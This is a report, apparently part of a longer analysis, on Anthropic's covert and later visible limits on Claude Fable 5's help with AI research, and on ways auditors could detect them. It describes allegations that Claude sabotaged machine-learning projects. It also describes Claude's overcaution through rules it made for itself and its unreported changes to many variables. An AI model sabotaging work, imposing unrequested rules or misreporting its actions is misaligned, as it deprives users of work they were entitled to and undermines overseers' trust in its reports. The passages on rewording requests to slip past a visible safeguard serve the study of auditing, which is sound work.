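According to section 1.5 of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as revised on 11 June, Anthropic's apps switch models automatically and tell the user which one handled the request. The API blocks the request and returns a reason, unless the developer has opted in to automatic switching. The section no longer names the three hidden methods or gives the traffic estimate, but the changelog records that Anthropic replaced an earlier description.

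Section 7.6 preserves some of the history, confirming that the first version changed Claude's capabilities while the model was running. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and "apparent distress" in Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards and is available only to selected partners. Anthropic then monitored distress through the model's outward behaviour and probes on its activations. A crude limit can therefore have detectable side effects, but Anthropic found no more apparent distress with the version it launched than with the unmodified model.

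Outsiders had little time to test the hidden version. An Anthropic employee later said the company withdrew it on 10 June, while the company's announcement described a change that would roll out that week. Either way, Anthropic suspended both models for all users on 12 June because of new US export controls and restored access on 1 July, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

### Arguments for and against hiding a safeguard

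*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time to achieve. Anthropic said it could aim an invisible safeguard more narrowly, which let it release the model quickly with very few false positives.

If a notice appears whenever the safeguard acts, a rival developer who wants help with a training pipeline can learn from a single request whether its wording triggers the safeguard. The developer can then reword the request until the notice disappears. Without a notice, the developer would have to measure the quality of many answers for each wording. A visible safeguard must therefore also catch likely rewordings, and a broader filter will catch more innocent requests. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while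 it refined the visible version.

This is a real advantage, but hiding the safeguard also keeps users from complaining about false positives, which is one of the usual ways to find them. A student whose harmless project set off the hidden limits would get poor help and might conclude that the model was bad at the task. Anthropic therefore had only its own measurements to support its claim of very few false positives, and it published no rate.

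Critics objected to both the secrecy and the restriction. Elie Bakouch, who works on AI training at the startup Prime Intellect, called the policy "lying to the user", according to MIT Sloan ME's *Anthropic Reverses Claude Restrictions After Research Community's Pushback*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, told followers that the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while weakening it for everyone else, which would increase the imbalance of power.

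The visible fallback answers Bakouch's objection but not Howard's, because Anthropic's rivals still get less help than Anthropic's own staff do. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepts that Anthropic is entitled to impose visible restrictions and treats the hidden restriction as the damaging one. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this kind of restriction altogether.

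Some critics overstated the policy's reach. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, suggested that it would hinder people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease, although its stated target was developing frontier language models. But a cancer researcher whose request Anthropic had misclassified would have had no way to find out, so Anthropic could not easily reassure such users.

### The sabotage accusations of November 2026

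On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again two versions of one model (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). This time it restricted research ability during training. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) quotes the company as saying it limited progress in the skills that could most directly accelerate AI development. As a result, the new models are only about as good as the earlier Opus 5.5 at improving language model architectures and at optimising kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on AI chips.

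Anthropic says this did not affect ordinary coding or traditional machine learning research, and that it does not alter these abilities while serving the model. Requests on a small set of topics, such as kernels for certain unusual chips, visibly fall back to Opus 5.

The Fable 5.2 limit literally meets this report's definition of covert, because answers about kernels come with no notice of it. But it is much less deceptive than the June version, because every user gets the same weights and Anthropic has published the level of performance to expect. In June, even a user who knew about the policy could not tell whether it had affected a given answer.

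In late November, users on X accused Claude of deliberately spoiling their machine learning projects. *Claude als Saboteur?* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes one developer's evidence. The developer compared a model that Claude had trained for 24,000 steps with one that Google's Gemini Neon had trained for only 4,000, then had Gemini review other projects. Gemini's review cited "active decisions" to slow down the developer's tools. This evidence is weak because a single comparison cannot distinguish sabotage from a poor choice of method, and the reviewer was a competing model.

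Edwin Arbus, an Anthropic employee, replied on 28 November that the company had not trained Claude to sabotage work. Arbus said people were sharing screenshots of the outdated June system card, and attributed many of the reports to "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it has made for itself during a long task. Arbus said the same thing happens with Opus 5.5, which did not receive the training changes. *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work* (Levytam, 2026) also reports this explanation. *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that the complaints covered a range of uses, including AI research, which fits a general fault better than a restriction aimed at AI research.

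Breunig had a similar problem while running unusual experiments. Claude treated offhand remarks as instructions and changed many variables at once without mentioning it. Written rules, such as changing only one thing at a time, largely fixed this. Models from other developers, including some whose safety restrictions had been removed, behaved in similar ways, so such failures can occur without sabotage. This does not rule out sabotage as the cause of other complaints.

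Breunig had seen no full records or repeatable experiments from the accusers. Confessions from Claude would not substitute for this evidence, because a model will almost always apologise when a user accuses it of a mistake, even if it made a good choice.

If Arbus's explanation is right, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 should make similar mistakes on the same long projects, and Fable should do at least about as well as Opus. If Fable did clearly worse than Opus 5.5 on machine learning but not on other long tasks, neither overcaution nor the announced limit would explain the result. As of 28 November, Cornelißen knew of no independent investigation. Cornelißen points out that the boundary of the training limit is unclear. Some work that users consider ordinary machine learning may fall inside it.

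### How many prompts an outsider would have needed

Suppose that an auditor in June had known nothing about the restriction and had sent Fable 5 random prompts. If the limits affect a share p of prompts, the chance that at least one of n prompts is affected is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 0.95 with p = 0.0003 gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9997) ≈ 9,985

The auditor would need about 10,000 prompts for a 95% chance of at least one hit. This assumes that the prompts are independent and resemble Fable's overall traffic, and that Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% is a share of requests. Most auditors could need many more, because Anthropic expected the affected traffic to come mainly from a few organisations.

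The limits could have been far more noticeable to those organisations. If they made up 0.1% of customers, sent 0.1% of the traffic and made all the affected requests, the limits would have applied to about 30% of their requests (0.03% / 0.1%). If they instead sent 3% of the traffic, the share would have been 1%.

Testing an affected prompt would also not be enough to reveal the limits. Ten thousand random prompts would include about three affected ones. Suppose that Fable normally succeeds at 80% of tasks but only 60% of affected ones. The three affected prompts would add an average of 0.6 failures to about 2,000 ordinary failures, and chance alone would change that total by about 40 from one sample to the next. Random testing could not have exposed the June limits at any realistic scale.

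The task becomes much easier once the auditor knows the topic. The auditor can give Fable one group of tasks on training pipelines and a control group of equally difficult tasks on other subjects. The number of tasks needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates in the two groups. The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% when there is no difference, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the assumed size. With rates of 80% and 60%, the calculation is

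7.85 × (0.16 + 0.24) / 0.04 ≈ 78.5

The auditor therefore needs 79 tasks per group, or 158 in total. (A common variant of the formula gives 82 per group.) Anthropic did not publish how much the limits reduced Fable's success, so the fall to 60% is only an illustration, and the number of tasks needed depends heavily on the size of the fall.

| Situation | Success rates compared | Tasks per group | Total tasks |
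|---|---|---|---|
| Known topic, large effect | 80% and 60% | 79 | 158 |
| Known topic, but the limits act on only half of the tasks | 80% and 70% | 291 | 582 |
| Known topic, small effect | 80% and 75% | 1,091 | 2,182 |
| Fifty possible topics, each with its own control group | 80% and 60% | 171 | 17,100 |

The last row uses a stricter standard of evidence. If an auditor tested 50 unrestricted topics at the 5% level, two or three would look suspicious by chance. Testing each topic at the 0.1% level (5% divided by 50) keeps the risk of any false alarm in the whole search to about 5%, but it more than doubles the number of tasks needed per group.

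These figures are also valid only if the two groups of tasks are equally difficult, which is hard to guarantee. Mythos 5 would have been a better control because it has the same weights, but only selected partners could use it, and Anthropic may have applied the research limits to those partners too.

An outsider could instead have used Opus 4.8 to measure difficulty. Suppose that Opus succeeds at 70% of both kinds of task, while Fable succeeds at 80% of the ordinary ones and 60% of those on training pipelines. Fable then leads by 10 points on ordinary tasks but trails by 10 on training pipelines. Detecting this reversal with the same reliability takes about 161 tasks in each of four groups, or 644 in total, because chance affects all four success rates. Even then, Fable might be worse at training pipelines for reasons unrelated to a safeguard.

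A prepared team could have run 158 or even 644 automatically scored tasks in two days, but it would have known which tasks to choose only because Anthropic had published the topic.

### From a weaker answer to its cause

If an auditor had found that Fable did unusually badly on training pipelines, they would still have had to work out why. Each of the three methods Anthropic named could have produced the same drop in success, as could a weakness in the original model or a faulty software update.

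The date of a test matters too, since results for Fable 5 from 9 June and 1 July could differ even though the model had the same name.

Outside evidence, such as the response times, token probabilities and controlled experiments Camargo mentions, can help narrow down how a limit was built in. For Fable, a leaked instruction would have pointed to the prompt, and unusually poor writing might have pointed to a steering vector. An add-on to the weights might have left neither clue. Only Anthropic's records could have confirmed which method the company used.

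### Comparing the service with a reference copy

A stronger test compares the public service with a copy of the model that the auditor knows to be unmodified. If both reveal the probabilities of the next word, Camargo suggests measuring the total variation distance between them:

δ = ½ × Σ |P_service(w) − P_reference(w)|

The sum covers every possible word w, and δ ranges from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for no overlap. In the earlier Orvel example, an adjustment changed the probabilities of "neglect" and "rain" from 80% and 20% to 10% and 90%, so the distance is ½ × (0.7 + 0.7) = 0.7.

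When a service returns only text, as many do, the auditor can collect answers to the same prompts from the service and the reference system, score them, and calculate the difference between the average scores. To check whether chance could explain this difference, the auditor shuffles the labels "service" and "reference" thousands of times and recalculates the difference each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a difference at least as large as the real one, the two systems probably behave differently.

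Camargo proposes scoring answers by using embeddings to measure whether they are closer in meaning to one framing than to another. This would suit a chatbot that blames rain instead of neglect, but it would probably miss the June limits, because a training program with a subtle flaw can look almost identical to a good one. To tell them apart, the auditor would need to run the code and measure the results.

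Outsiders could not have made this comparison in June, because Anthropic does not publish Fable's weights. An auditor with a protected copy could have, and would probably have found the hidden limits by testing tasks on training pipelines. Random prompts would again have failed to reveal them, since the service would have matched the copy on about 99.97% of those prompts.

The test would not detect the Fable 5.2 limit. Anthropic says it built that limit into the model during training, so the service and the reference weights should match. A match would support Anthropic's statement that it does not alter the model's research abilities while serving it, but it would not rule out sabotage learned in training. Finding such sabotage would require the white-box methods described in the previous section or a version of the model from before the change.

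A mismatch can also have an innocent cause, such as the compression that brought censorship back in Perplexity's model.

### Signed records of what the service runs

Cryptographic attestation tries to prove which software produced an answer. It relies on a protected area of a processor, called a trusted execution environment, that can measure the programs loaded into it and sign a record of the result. Camargo proposes a record of the form

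R = Sign_K(H(θ), H(I), H(S), H(C), t)

H is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. The record contains the time (t) and fingerprints of the weights (θ), the rules applied while the model runs (I), the settings for choosing words (S) and the serving code (C). K is the secret key that signs the record. An auditor can check the signature and compare the fingerprints with those of approved files without the operator having to publish the files.

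In June, such a record could have shown that Anthropic was running Fable with an additional set of rules. The fingerprint would not have revealed what the rules did, because a hash cannot be turned back into the file. An authorised auditor would have had to read the rules to find the part that weakened answers. The record would have shown that the rules were loaded, but not whether they had affected a particular answer, unless the software logged each use.

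The formula has no separate entry for hidden prompts, although Camargo's proposed list for describing a whole deployment does. If an operator attested only to the weights, changing the prompt would not change the fingerprint. A small add-on could also go undetected if the software loaded it from a separate file that the record did not cover.

Camargo also recommends a signed log of every change to the rules, stored so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. For Fable 5, such a log would have shown exactly when the hidden limits ended. In November, an auditor could have used it to check Anthropic's statement that the company no longer altered Claude's research abilities at run time.

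Attestation cannot show that a policy is fair or that a model was trained honestly. Fable 5.2 would produce a valid record even with its training limit in place, because the weights would be the ones Anthropic had approved. Camargo's proposal is also conceptual and has not been tested on a commercial service.

### Notices to users

Disclosure is much simpler than the other methods and can reveal things they cannot. The June system card listed the topic, the three possible methods and the estimated share of traffic, none of which readers could have worked out from a handful of answers. The announcement about Fable 5.2 revealed a limit that a comparison with reference weights would miss.

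Unlike a general announcement, the visible fallback helps a user judge a particular answer, because it shows a message in the app or returns a reason code in the API. Cornelißen reports that Anthropic's documentation uses the category "frontier_llm" for such refusals and warns that harmless machine learning work can trigger it. A developer who gets this code can try another model or report a mistake, but a silently weakened answer would not prompt them to do either.

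Notices depend on the company's honesty. If Claude makes a strange decision and no notice appears, the user can't tell whether the cause is an ordinary error or an undisclosed restriction. This is why the fallback did not prevent the accusations in November. An auditor with complete, signed logs could compare the number of times a safeguard acted with the number of notices users received, and investigate any difference.
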